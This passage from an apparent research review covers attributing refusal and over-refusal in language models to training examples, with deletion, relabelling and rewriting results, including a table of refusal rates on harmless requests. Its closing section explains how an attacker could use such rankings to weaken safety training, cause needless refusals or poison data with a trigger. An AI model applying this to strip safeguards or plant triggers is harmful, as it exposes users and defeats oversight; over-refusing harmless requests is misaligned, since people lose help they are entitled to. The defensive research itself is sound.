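Rosser and Lee scored refusal on 100 questions and did not test epistemic abstention, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that deletion leaves "I don't know" responses largely unchanged. For safety refusal, the natural next test is to have a judge choose 10% and 25% of the Tülu examples to delete.

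Results from another stage of training suggest that such a deletion could work. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) investigated why OLMo 2 7B began to comply after DPO with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire built a probe from the difference between the model's complying and refusing responses, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and rejected responses.

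Deleting the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest, about 8% of the 378,000, reduced harmful responses by 63% without increasing over-refusal. The probe did better than a judge and a gradient method at that size, but both did better than the probe in the smallest deletion. In many of the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels looked wrong. Here too, swapping the labels worked better than deleting the pairs, cutting harmful responses by 78% with a small loss in mathematics performance.

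### Acting on a list of flagged examples

A defender may want a model to refuse less. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. They first fitted a simple formula that predicts refusal from 75 features of the model's activations, such as one for violent scenes. They then estimated how a training step on each example would change the formula, and flagged examples that mainly affected unrelated features. For instance, training on a refusal to write about murdering a warthog also made the model associate descriptions of religious groups with refusing.

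| Training data | Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | Harmless requests refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without examples flagged by a threshold | 96 | 36 |
| Without flagged examples that a person also judged unsuitable | 96 | 28 |

Human review helped more than the automatic threshold. But the experiment used one random seed. It also had no control with randomly deleted examples, so over-refusal might have fallen simply because the training set had fewer refusals, as Habibi and colleagues acknowledge. Even the best version refused seven times as many harmless requests as the original model.

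These results suggest that a defender should look at what the flagged examples have in common before deciding whether to delete or rewrite them. If the examples openly show the unwanted behaviour, as planted refusals do, a judge or probe can find them, and deletion may be enough if it removes nearly all of them. If the behaviour seems to come from many parts of the data, rewriting is more promising.

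However, flagging clean examples by mistake is worse when they are rewritten than when they are deleted. Deleting 100 clean examples from a set of 10,000 does little harm, but replacing their responses with stock refusals would teach the model to refuse 100 ordinary requests. Writing a proper answer to each question avoids this problem but takes more work than using a template.

Price is seldom a reason to prefer influence scores. Once Goodfire had built its probe, scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. For Rosser and Lee, retraining cost more than any of the scoring. A defender who only wants to restore lost refusals could first try a short repair like the one by Zhang, He and colleagues, which doesn't require finding the cause or retraining from scratch. Retraining needs a control run with randomly chosen examples, because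 several apparent successes in these studies turned out to be no better than that control.

### The same ranking in an attacker's hands

An attacker could also use a list of the examples that most affect refusal to choose which ones to change. Luo and colleagues warn that their technique could weaken safety training or cause excessive refusals, and it did both in their experiments. Habibi and colleagues note that someone could use their method to find and remove the examples that protect against a particular kind of harm. An attacker could also keep only the worst examples. Kowal and colleagues found that training on the top 10 to 20% of a partly harmful dataset could make a model considerably more "evil" than training on all of it.

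An attacker may not need access to the target model and could plan changes on a small public one instead. Luo and colleagues ranked examples with OLMo2-1B and rewrote the same ones in the training data of the three larger models. The effects varied in size but were generally much larger than those of random rewriting. A defender can also save computation by ranking examples with a small model.

Still, the ranking gives an attacker only a modest advantage in removing refusals, since rewriting random examples removed more than two-thirds as many. Each version changed 1,600 examples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only a few dozen poisoned ones to make a model comply when the prompt contained a trigger. The ranking could be more useful for causing needless abstention, because random rewriting caused little of it.

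This attack requires the ability to alter chosen responses in someone else's dataset, which is harder than contributing new examples. Comparing the dataset with an earlier saved copy would reveal such edits, but not responses that a contributor wrote that way from the start.
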